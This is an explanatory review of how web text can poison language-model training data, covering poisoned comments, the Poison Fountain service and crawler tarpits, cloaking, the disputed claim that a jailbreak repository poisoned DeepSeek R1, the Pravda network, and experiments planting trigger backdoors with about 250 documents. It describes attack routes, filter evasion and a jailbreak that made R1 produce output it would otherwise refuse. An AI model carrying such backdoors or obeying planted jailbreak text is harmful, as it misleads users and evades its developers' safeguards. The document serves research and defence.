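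Common Crawl fits none of these assumptions. It crawls the web about once a month and saves whatever it finds. If an attacker buys an expired domain that appeared in an earlier crawl, the crawler will probably visit it again and save his new pages. No moderators review them, so he doesn't need to hurry as the Wikipedia attacker does. He can also link from these pages to other domains he owns, which the crawler may then save too. Carlini and colleagues did not try this, but they spent 84 cents searching ten years of Common Crawl's records for common types of domain, to check how much it would cost to find suitable ones.

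Common Crawl is so large that one attacker could hardly affect much of it directly. But trainers rarely use all of it, and selecting a subset can raise the attacker's share. One megabyte of text is 2.5 billionths of Common Crawl. If that megabyte passed the filters used to build CC-100, a dataset of web text in many languages, it would be about 12 millionths of the English part and 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

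Common Crawl also lacks the trusted "golden" snapshot that the hash defense needs, and it has no earlier version of many pages. Its crawl of late September and early October 2022 collected 3.15 billion pages, 1.3 billion of them at addresses that no previous crawl had visited.

Hashes of Common Crawl pages exist. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a 340-terabyte text collection from the 2013 to 2022 crawls, where each record has a digest "for data integrity". The digest identifies whatever the crawler received from the site, including an attacker's page if the attacker already owned the site by then.

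## Comments posted on other people's websites

An attacker can post poisoned text on many websites without owning the domain or waiting for it to expire, and a crawler that saves a blog post will often save the readers' comments too. HalfLife, introduced in July 2026, is a method for estimating how much text posted this way would end up in a language model's training data. It covers ordinary websites and accounts for the programs that clean crawled text, whereas Carlini and colleagues had studied a few well-known sources and had not followed their poison through cleaning.

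The method treats the route as a chain of probabilities. A comment enters the training data only if the page accepts it, a crawler saves it, and an extraction program keeps it when turning the page into plain text. The page must then pass the developer's filters and not be removed as a duplicate. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the text, which the poison must survive too.

### Which pages accept comments

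The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from 200 files of a late-2025 Common Crawl release and reported that 3.4% had comment systems. They also used 100 files to break down comment pages by software. That breakdown lists 372,883 pages with a comment system, about twice the number of pages in the sample, so the two counts must come from different selections of pages and cannot be combined. WordPress, a program for running blogs and other sites, was present on 85% of the pages in the breakdown. Visitors could post without creating an account on 84,429 pages, or about 23% of the breakdown.

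The researchers obtained these figures by looking for comment forms in the saved code of each page, which does not show what happens after somebody submits a comment. They acknowledge that their count may be too high, because a site may hold comments until the owner approves them or block automated posting. Because of the risk of harm, they posted nothing on real websites and instead installed WordPress on their own machines with settings that allow anonymous comments. Their test comments appeared on the page, which confirms that the software publishes a stranger's comment if the settings permit it. The test did not measure how many site owners would leave a suspicious comment up.

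### From the saved page to plain text

Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it, without running any scripts. Some other crawlers load the page in a browser and run its scripts before saving it. The test comment appeared in both versions, and it remained after the researchers extracted the text with Resiliparse, a program that strips out a page's code and menus. The test covered only WordPress. Comment services such as Disqus and Facebook Comments usually load their text from another company's server, so the comments may be missing from a page saved without running scripts.

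Whether the extractor keeps comments can depend on a single setting. In Resiliparse, a setting determines whether comment sections count as main content. Trafilatura, another widely used extractor, includes comments unless the user turns them off. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) turned them off when they built a dataset from 26 crawls of German university websites. This removes every comment that the extractor recognizes as one, but it doesn't remove guests' contributions to a forum or a wiki, where they are the main text of the page.

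Removing all comments would also remove some useful corrections and answers. A developer might prefer to sort pages by type and treat discussion pages with more suspicion, but this is hard to do precisely. *Organize the Web* (2025) introduced a tool that sorts web pages by topic and format. It merged comment sections and discussion forums into one category because the language models it used could not confidently distinguish them.

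### Filters that grade whole pages

To estimate the later stages, the HalfLife researchers used the published process behind Dolma 3, the training data for an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model, gives the numbers for the full dataset. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They removed non-English, repetitive and spam-like pages, as well as pages from blocked addresses or of unsuitable length, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. A small classifier then gave each remaining document a quality score.

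All these filters except the one for repeated passages keep or discard whole documents. A comment is usually a small part of its page, so a page with a good article will probably pass regardless of what a stranger has written below it. In one HalfLife test, the comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The text passed with a quality score of about 0.003, nearly 300 times the threshold.

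The Olmo 3 developers repeated high-scoring documents in their training data, so a comment under a high-scoring article would be repeated along with the article. In one of their examples, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of the data and use the top 5% seven times.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier attempts had survived, but survival did not rise significantly. They had warned that attackers could exploit the openness of projects such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish their filters, and this result makes that danger look smaller. It also suggests that developers may gain less protection than they hope from keeping their filters secret, since the comments that passed did not need much tuning.

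Deduplication is harder to reproduce on a small scale. The Olmo 3 developers compared documents across all 104 releases and kept the most recent version from each group of near-copies, so if a guest adds a comment between two crawls, the version with the comment is kept. A sample from a single release misses both this effect and any duplicates in other releases. HalfLife's pages date from late 2025, a year after the cutoff for Dolma 3, so the study estimates what the process would do to such pages, not what is in Olmo 3.

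### A calculation from start to finish

Suppose somebody left one comment on every page with a comment system. No one could do this in practice, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The example below is an illustration that combines HalfLife's results with the counts for all of Dolma 3, and HalfLife does not make this estimate itself. The estimate could be too high or too low, because pages with comments may pass the filters at a different rate from other pages.

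| Stage | Share that survives | Pages left out of 1,000,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 | HalfLife's study of crawled pages |
| The site publishes the comment and the crawler saves it | 100% | 34,000 | Assumed from the WordPress test |
| The extractor keeps the comment | 100% | 34,000 | Assumed from the WordPress test |
| The page passes the first filters | 15.4% | 5,200 | *Olmo 3* |
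| The page survives removal of exact copies | 33.1% | 1,700 | *Olmo 3* |
| It survives removal of near-copies and repeated passages | 75.8% | 1,300 | *Olmo 3* |
| It scores high enough on quality | 60% | 790 | The example in *Olmo 3* |
| Rewriting preserves the claim | 65.3% | 510 | HalfLife's rewriting test |

Multiplied together, the rates are

0.034 × 1 × 1 × 0.154 × 0.331 × 0.758 × 0.6 × 0.653 ≈ 0.0005,

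or about one page in 2,000. The last row applies only to developers who rewrite their data, and the process that *Olmo 3* describes for web pages has no such step. Without it, the result is about one page in 1,300.

These small numbers make the filters look more protective than they are, because the filters also remove harmless pages. Of the original million pages, only about 23,000 reach the end of the quality selection, and 790 of those carry the comment. That is 3.4%, the same share as at the beginning. In general,

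share after filtering = share before filtering × (survival rate of commented pages ÷ survival rate of all pages).

The filters reduce the poison's share only if they remove commented pages more often than others.

An attacker would reach far fewer pages than this. The smallest dose in HalfLife's training experiments was 0.001% of all tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Dolma 3's web pages come to about 8 trillion tokens, so that dose would be 80 million tokens, or 1.6 million surviving comments of 50 tokens each. That would be a large spam campaign, and nobody has tested how many of its comments real websites would publish. The researchers conclude that comments could exceed known thresholds for poisoning. This is more plausible for backdoors, which other experimenters have planted with a few hundred documents, than for attacks that need a fixed share of the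 data.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test whether this destroys poison, the HalfLife researchers took four attacks from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and put each into more than 250 documents that had passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each document paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

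| Attack | What has to survive | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Belief manipulation | A claim that one product or company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Jailbreaking | The trigger for unsafe answers | 6.7% |
| Denial of service | The trigger and a string of random characters | 1.2% |
| Instruction extraction | A word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed poison that depends on exact characters but kept most of the poison that depends on meaning. In the jailbreaking documents, the trigger was nearly always gone, but the unsafe answers survived in 70% of them. Without the trigger, the documents can no longer teach the backdoor, but a model can still learn from the harmful text that remains. The test used only one rewriting model and one instruction, and another model judged most of the results, so the percentages may not apply to other systems.

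The result also shows that hashes can miss known poison, because a rewritten page has a new hash even if it keeps the false claim. A trainer who later learns that a page was poisoned can find the rewritten copy only if somebody recorded which page the copy came from.

### What the comments did to small models

The researchers chose belief manipulation for their training experiments because opinions survive rewriting best. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing text that praised Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model preferred the praised company.

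The largest model preferred it in 52.5% of tests after training on clean data, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, and 71.5% with a hundred times as much poison. The smaller amount was therefore enough to cause more than half of the total increase.

The effect was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which the developer trains the model on example conversations. The clean version of the largest model then chose the favored name 51.3% of the time, and the poisoned versions chose it between 53.6% and 54.6% of the time. The original poison was labeled as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed those labels, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

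This is good evidence that comment-like text can influence a model during pretraining, but weak evidence that the influence would reach people who use a finished chatbot. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers set the amount of poison rather than basing it on a simulated comment campaign.

The influence of comments on AI search is easier to demonstrate, but it doesn't depend on training, because a search tool can read a comment when a user asks a question. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes a Cornell Tech study of research agents, which search the web and write a report on what they find. When the search results contained about 13 words of planted text, the agents mentioned a fictional product in 38% to 51% of their answers. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026)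 reports that groups posting falsehoods online once caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Neither case is evidence that a comment changed a model's weights.

### Why advertisements are not a workable route

Advertisers also put text on other people's pages, and advertising networks place much of it automatically, without the site owner approving each advertisement. HalfLife examined more than a million of these advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders, because a script fetches the advertisement only when someone opens the page in a browser. HalfLife could not identify the type of most of the rest, and a few were image banners. It found no text advertisements.

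They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser with scripts running. Most slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held an iframe, a window onto another site whose contents the browser keeps separate from the host page. An extractor that reads the host page does not capture the text inside. Another 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, which the researchers inspected by hand. Two thirds of it was Google's own topic suggestions, the rest was stray program code, and none came from an advertiser.

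Automatically placed advertisements are therefore a poor way to poison text data, at least for these two kinds of crawler. The networks use iframes to keep advertisements separate from the host page, which protects training data only by accident. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other advertising that the site's owner approves, so their result does not apply to paid text that appears as part of the page.

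### How far the estimate applies to other developers

HalfLife measures how common comment systems and advertising slots are in real pages saved by Common Crawl. It simulates the posting of comments, the filtering of commented pages, the rewriting and the training. It does not test the moderators and spam filters that a real campaign would also face.

A private developer's results could differ considerably because, as the researchers note, large AI companies may crawl different sites, visit them more or less often, and filter the pages differently. Public projects also make different choices. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same Common Crawl pages through three extractors and then applied the same filters to each version. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. They did not track comments, but the result shows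 how much the choice of extractor can change a dataset's contents.

Li and colleagues recommend combining the pages that survive under different extractors, which gave them up to 71% more text. This might also help a poisoner, because a page that fails under one extractor may pass under another, and a comment that one extractor removes may remain in another's version. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and it would depend on which version the developer keeps when several survive.

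The estimate is least informative about languages other than English, because the Dolma 3 filters discard non-English pages. The HalfLife researchers suspect that smaller languages are at greater risk, since the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the available text.

### What integrity checks find on a commented page

A stranger might post a comment on someone's hiking blog that praises one brand of boots with invented test results, and a crawler might later save the page. The invented results would be in the training data even though the blogger still owns the domain, the crawler's connection to the site was genuine, and the trainer's copy matches the curator's hash.

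All these results are correct, because the blog is set up to publish what visitors write and the comment was already on the page at the reference moment.

A hash taken in September would not match the December page, but a harmless new comment would have caused the same mismatch. HalfLife suggests that developers use such comparisons more modestly, treating a page as riskier if new comments have appeared since the last crawl. Idahl and colleagues keep the kind of record this would require, linking different versions of the text found at the same address.

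Suppose the teacher notices the comment in January and deletes it. The December copy of her page still contains it. Responding to an accusation that it had misled publishers about removals, Common Crawl explains that it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it removes the affected addresses from later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools. Anyone who had already downloaded the December files still has the comment, and those files still match their hashes.

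### Whose page and whose words

A provenance record that described only the page would not reveal the problem either. Every entry in the record that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would be true, but a reader would naturally assume that everything on the page came from the teacher. The records in *RefinedGAW* have the same limit, because they list the addresses, hosts, crawls and capture times for each text but not who wrote each passage. This does little harm there, since the extractor was set to leave comments out.

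The problem gets worse if a developer uses the record to decide whom to trust. A rule that favors well-regarded domains would also favor the comments on them. The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' paper had to buy an expired domain to benefit from its place in a dataset, but a commenter can benefit from a site's good name while its owner still runs it. The HalfLife researchers suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would reduce the risk but also penalize the teacher's own writing for what others might add.

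A record kept per author would give the teacher's article and the stranger's comment different entries, so a developer could keep the first and discard the second. If somebody later exposed the stranger, the developer could remove that account's comments from every site in the dataset. The record might also reveal patterns that no single page would show, such as one account praising the same boots on 4,000 blogs.

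A record of who wrote a comment would not show whether it is benign, because both verified and anonymous commenters can write poison or good advice. On sites that require no account, visitors can type any name, so an attacker could appear as thousands of different people. Verifying names would take effort from every participating site and would reveal the identities of many harmless commenters to anyone who obtained the data.

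Much of the available information also disappears during extraction. In the HalfLife WordPress test, the extracted text still contained the commenter's name, "TestUser0", on the line above the comment, but nothing marked it as a name or showed where the guest's words ended.

A simpler record would label each passage as the site's own text or a visitor's, without identifying the visitor. The extractor could add the label before discarding the page's code, which often marks the comment section. Developers could then apply stricter filters to visitors' text, as the HalfLife researchers propose, and keep the comments that pass. The label would preserve visitors' anonymity, and a spammer could not evade it by inventing new names. It would fail where the page's code does not separate visitors' text from the owner's, and it would not protect against an owner who writes the poison into the article.

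## Site owners who publish poison themselves

The owner of a working website can publish poison on her own pages. The site's certificate is genuine, the text reaches the crawler unaltered, and an accurate record of its origin names her site. She doesn't need another site to publish her text or have to wait for a domain's holder to stop paying. Attackers who buy expired domains face that wait, while those who post comments depend on other sites to publish them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which introduced HalfLife, studies the comment route.

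### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty text and code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on 12 January 2026 that it had launched the week before. Its operators are anonymous. A source inside the project told The Register, a technology news site, that its members work for major US AI companies, and the claim rests on that person's word. The operators write on the project's website that they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

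The people behind Poison Fountain ask site owners to distribute its material. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, site owners embed links that lead crawlers to it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, in which the owner sets her web server to forward crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain and return whatever comes back. The developer has posted ready-made settings for common server programs such as Nginx and Apache.

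A crawler that follows a link ends up on Poison Fountain's own domain, which a trainer who knows about it can block. With forwarding, the poison appears under the address of an ordinary site, and the site's owner vouches for text she has never read. Between February and June 2026 the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, and each took effect without any action by the site owners. The developer could switch from faulty code to something more targeted on every participating site at once.

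Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. About half were code and half were text, most of it in the style of technical documentation. Three annotators checked a sample of 322 by hand for nonexistent functions, real functions used wrongly, false statements and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 68% of the sample. One program had two branches swapped, so it wrote an empty value whenever there was something to save. A sports report covered a game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

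The annotators found nothing wrong with the remaining third. They did not audit ordinary code from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, in the same way, so there is no comparable figure for it. The two were about equal on one automatic check. Among Python files that used the language's standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's and 3.8% of ordinary ones referred to a name that does not exist in that library.

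### Showing crawlers a different page

A site that shows crawlers different text from human visitors is cloaking. This is easy to do because most crawlers give their name with every request, and some companies also publish the network addresses that their crawlers use. The server looks up the name or address in a list and chooses its response accordingly. (Zhang and colleagues use "image cloaking" for something else, namely altering a picture slightly to mislead image models.)

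Suppose a programmer forwards crawlers from her blog to Poison Fountain, while her readers still see her real articles. If a curator hears a rumor about the blog and opens it in his browser, he sees the same articles and decides the blog is harmless. But the copy his crawler saved contains invented documentation that the blog's readers have never seen. If he hashes that copy, the hash protects the invented documentation instead of the real articles.

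Cloaking hides poison from people who might otherwise notice it, because the server shows the poisoned page only to crawlers. By contrast, a malicious edit to Wikipedia is visible to volunteers who might revert it, and a blogger can notice a strange comment under her article. A curator can check for cloaked poison by reading the stored copy, or by fetching the page twice, once under the crawler's name and once as an ordinary browser on an unrelated network, and comparing the results. A difference is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove an attack, since sites also vary their pages by country and device and change them from minute to minute.

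Some owners who cloak want to make crawling expensive, not to change a model. They run a crawler tarpit, a program that gives a crawler an endless maze of generated pages. Two such programs, Nepenthes and Iocaine, were released in January 2025. Nepenthes produces its text with a Markov generator, which chooses each word based on what followed the preceding words in a sample of real writing. The text is plausible for a phrase or two but makes no sense as a whole. Iocaine's pages contain little besides titles, strings of words and more links.

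To measure how much work a tarpit makes for a crawler, Zhang and colleagues ran Iocaine on their own machine beside a control site with the same number of links per page. Their crawler finished the control site after 395 requests. They stopped it in Iocaine after 1,500 requests, with 5,053 addresses still to visit. A tarpit can waste a crawler's requests even if none of its text reaches a model, though some of the text may end up in training data as a by-product.

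### A page that changes on every request

Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, and 98% of 2,000 responses were unique. How the curator publishes the dataset determines whether a hash check stops such a page.

Suppose first that a dataset curator publishes an index of addresses with hashes. His program fetches a Poison Fountain page and records its hash. When a trainer later fetches the same address, the text has changed, so the hashes differ and the trainer discards the page. A hash check isn't expected to keep out poison written by the site's owner, and it does so here only because the owner's text keeps changing. If she had served the same faulty program to everybody, the hashes would have matched. A Nepenthes page could pass the check, because its developer describes the pages as random but deterministic, meaning that a given address returns the same text each time.

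By contrast, a trainer who downloads Common Crawl's archive months later gets the text saved at t1, which matches its recorded hash no matter how many other versions the server has produced since. Zhang and colleagues downloaded real pages of tool output from the archive, compared each page with its recorded hash and then ran it through several sets of training-data filters.

The constant changes also make the poison harder to trace. LAION could remove links to known abuse images by comparing hashes with a list, but a list of hashes of Poison Fountain's past pages would not match its next one. Searching for distinctive phrases works no better. Each defect the annotators confirmed appeared in only one of the 2,000 documents, while the strings that recurred were harmless text such as license notices and the names of real functions. A trainer who finds one poisoned page can look for others from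 the same address, but can't use its wording to find poison elsewhere.

### What Common Crawl stored

To find out whether any of this output reaches training data, Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for posts that disclosed the address of a site running one of the tools. After removing news links and placeholders, they had eight addresses that were said to serve generated text. They looked up each one in Common Crawl's index and opened every archived page, because a domain's presence in the index does not show what the crawler received.

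Three of the eight had tool output in the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026:

| Source | Pages captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |

The other five had produced nothing usable. One site blocked AI crawlers, another returned only a message that the crawler was making too many requests, and a third built its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved the page without it. The count leaves out two sites run by Iocaine's developer because no post in the Reddit data had disclosed them. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct documents from those two sites.

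These numbers are tiny beside the 3.15 billion pages that a single crawl collected in 2022. They are also poor evidence of how much Poison Fountain appeals to site owners, because all three sources belong to the people who built the tools, and the 14 Poison Fountain documents came from the project's feed. The researchers found one independent deployment of Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. In the project's Reddit group, the developer wrote more than half of the posts with a known author. AdNews reported that another Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers in August 2026, but following a group takes much less effort than reconfiguring a server.

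Commercial crawlers may have collected more, but their operators do not publish what they fetch or keep, so the researchers relied on Common Crawl.

They also looked for tool output in FineWeb, a public training dataset made by filtering Common Crawl. The edition they examined ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so only Nepenthes output could be in it. They searched two monthly crawls totaling more than 443 million documents and found one Nepenthes page. It contained the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. Its timestamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. This is solid evidence that tarpit pages can reach a released dataset but rarely do.

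### How the output compares with ordinary text

The researchers rebuilt four published sets of filters. Three are for text: those of FineWeb, of C4, an older collection from Google, and of DCLM-baseline, the filtered dataset from DataComp-LM. The fourth is the set that the developers of StarCoder2, a code-writing model, used for programs. For comparison they ran unfiltered Common Crawl pages, text already in FineWeb and genuine software documentation through the same text filters. The shares that survived were:

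| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM-baseline filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Genuine software documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Among ordinary web pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb's filters and 46.8% survived C4's. FineWeb removes Poison Fountain's text more often than it removes these English pages, and C4 removes the two at about the same rate. Poison Fountain seems to do better than the ordinary web under two of the three sets of filters when pages in all languages are counted, but that is because most of the ordinary pages failed for not being in English.

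FineWeb's filters remove Poison Fountain text largely by accident, because of its format. They require most words on a page to contain a letter, a rule that C4's filters lack, and Zhang and colleagues trace most of the removals to this rule. Documentation is full of numbers and symbols, so the rule removes genuine manuals at an even higher rate. A generator that wrote more news reports and fewer manuals would probably lose much less of its output.

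The home-made tarpit shows how much format matters. The researchers rebuilt its page layout and filled it with their own nonsensical Markov text, and 91.9% of the pages survived FineWeb's filters. When they removed the period at the end of each paragraph, only 16.4% survived.

Poisoned code got through the filters most easily. StarCoder2's filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, compared with 95.0% of files taken directly from GitHub, and in the audited sample the surviving programs were faulty about as often as before filtering. All ten of the code documents in Common Crawl's archive passed too. But StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories, not web pages, so the result shows what would happen if somebody uploaded the programs to GitHub. A tool called Slopinator automates such uploads, but nobody has measured how much of its output is on GitHub.

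Zhang and colleagues also tested three poisoning attacks that other researchers had already shown to work on models. One hides a rare word in movie reviews to mislead a text classifier, another makes a code-completion model suggest unsafe code, and the third, SUDO, uses a trigger to switch off a chatbot's refusals. They ran each poisoned document and its clean original through the filters. The survival rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned version survived more often because the attack had replaced a short refusal with a long, fluent answer. This is good evidence that filters for web text do not detect effective poison, but weaker evidence about how such attacks would fare in practice. SUDO, for instance, was designed for the human ratings that developers use late in training, which do not pass through web filters.

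### Intending to poison a model and succeeding

Poison Fountain resembles these attacks in its purpose and in getting past filters. Zhang and colleagues do not show that it has similar effects on a model, because they did not train one on its output or report any other test of its effects.

Poison Fountain may have little effect in its present form. According to SC Media, it was inspired by research in which a small amount of malicious data significantly impaired a model. Controlled backdoor experiments repeatedly pair one trigger with one behavior, but Poison Fountain's errors are different every time. Training on 250 of its documents would expose a model to hundreds of unrelated mistakes with no common trigger. The model might still learn a general tendency, such as getting conditions backwards, but its training data would also contain far more code that gets them right.

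A general decline in quality is therefore the more plausible result, but it would take a large amount of poisoned material. How much is unknown, and would depend on how many sites joined, what the commercial crawlers kept and how much faulty code the training data already contained. Landymore wrote in January 2026 that it was unclear how widely owners would adopt the method and whether AI companies could easily filter out the poison. Public evidence since then suggests that only a handful of enthusiasts have adopted it.

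### Did planted text change DeepSeek R1?

In *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post for the bug-bounty program 0DIN, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claimed that text in a public GitHub repository had poisoned R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This goes further than anything measured for Poison Fountain. The repository belonged to Pliny, a pseudonymous specialist in jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and held jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

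If the claim is true, the author poisoned his own pages, and no integrity check would have revealed it.

The evidence in the post is a single prompt instructing the model to research what Pliny has written about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself in the same way. R1 complied and produced output that it should have refused. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator say this worked without a live internet connection, and conclude that the model must have learned the jailbreak in training. Elsewhere, they make the weaker claim that the model was "trained on or partially informed by" the repository. "Partially informed by" would also cover a model that looked the repository up.

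A page that a search tool fetches while a chatbot is answering doesn't change the model's weights, so it is not data poisoning. If instructions hidden in the page take over the model, the attack is prompt injection. Pliny has described doing this with another model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. In a post that appears in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, he said that his jailbreak used the model's search tool to reach instructions he had "seeded into the internet months ago".

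The question was unusually easy to test for R1 because DeepSeek had released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware could have run the model on a computer with no network connection. The post doesn't describe such a test, though its statement about live connections may well be correct.

Ruling out live search would still leave two other explanations. R1 might have complied with any confident request to "liberate" itself, whatever name it contained. Repeating the prompt with an invented name would have tested this, but the post reports no such control. Or the name might have mattered because R1's training data included news stories and social media posts about Pliny, even if it didn't include his repository. Separating those sources would require searching DeepSeek's training data, which the company has not published, or training a similar model without the repository.

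Banerjee and Aarne later state the claim more firmly. They write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" and offer this as their evidence that such attacks are already happening, but their only source is the 0DIN post. I think R1 had probably learned something about Pliny from public text, since he was well known among people who discuss jailbreaks online. But the post does not establish that his repository gave the model a behavior it would otherwise have lacked.

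### The Pravda network

The Pravda network raises the same question of training or search. It is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a US organization that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that they might really be meant for crawlers, a practice it called "LLM grooming". It estimated that the network publishes more than three million articles a year.

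NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea in an audit published in March 2025. Its analysts chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody who wanted to spread it. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim. NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" Western AI tools.

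In 56 of the answers, the chatbot linked to an article on one of the network's sites. Those links are the audit's best evidence that the network had any influence, and they suggest that it came through search rather than training, because a chatbot that links to a particular recent article has most likely just retrieved it. The answers without links are harder to interpret. The model might have learned the claim in training, from the Pravda sites or from the outlets they copy, or it might have accepted the claim because the question presupposed it.

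Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed NewsGuard's interpretation later that year in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's journal on misinformation. They tested four chatbots with their own questions and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site. The references tended to appear in answers on narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They call such a gap a data void, and argue that chatbots cite the network there because a search finds little else, not because the network has manipulated the models.

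The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and two thirds of its questions assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses but a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see. Alyukov and colleagues tested fewer chatbots, and the low rate at which those chatbots repeated the claims does not prove that the articles did not affect the weights. Neither team could inspect the training data, and neither compared a model trained on the articles with one trained without them.

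On the published evidence, retrieval explains the chatbots' links to the network better than training does. A company whose chatbot finds the articles through search can stop the links at once by excluding the network's domains from the results. But if a model learned the false claims in training, those claims will stay in its weights even after the domains are excluded.

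## Backdoors from documents that the attacker wrote

Settling the questions about DeepSeek R1 and the Pravda network would require comparing models trained with and without the suspect text. Researchers who train their own models can do this because they choose the training data. Two groups have done so, using documents of the kind an attacker could write and publish on their own site. Their backdoors did not require changing anything that someone else had written or vouched for.

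### Gibberish after 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for matching data to model size. This came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, and trained three models per configuration to see how much the results varied by chance.

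Each poisoned document contained a passage from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was a denial-of-service attack, in which a model writes normally until the trigger appears in its input and then produces gibberish. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests that someone could put such a phrase on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its pages.

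To test the attack, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is high when tokens are hard to predict, as in gibberish. An increase of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while text after untriggered passages stayed coherent. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

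### Why the count mattered and the percentage did not

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Both models learned the backdoor from 250 documents, whereas the largest would have needed about 5,400 if success had depended on the percentage.

These models differed in both size and amount of training data, and a larger model may learn more from each example, which could hide the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. In another test, they took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They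 varied the share of poisoned documents from 0.1% to 5%, but runs that had seen the same number of poisoned documents had similar attack success rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

The number of poisoned documents mattered most, but how they were grouped during training also had some effect. A training program processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. When many poisoned documents fell into the same batch, the attack needed more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behavior. This would rarely hinder a real attacker, whose few documents would almost always land in different batches.

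Clean text probably does so little to dilute a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger. Even billions of ordinary pages don't show a model what follows a phrase that the attacker invented, so they don't contradict the poison. Other pages about a well-known company, by contrast, may outweigh a false claim about it.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to always answer in German. The lists contained no German, and a user called Michael requested all of them. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, requested by other users and written without the German instruction, the model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

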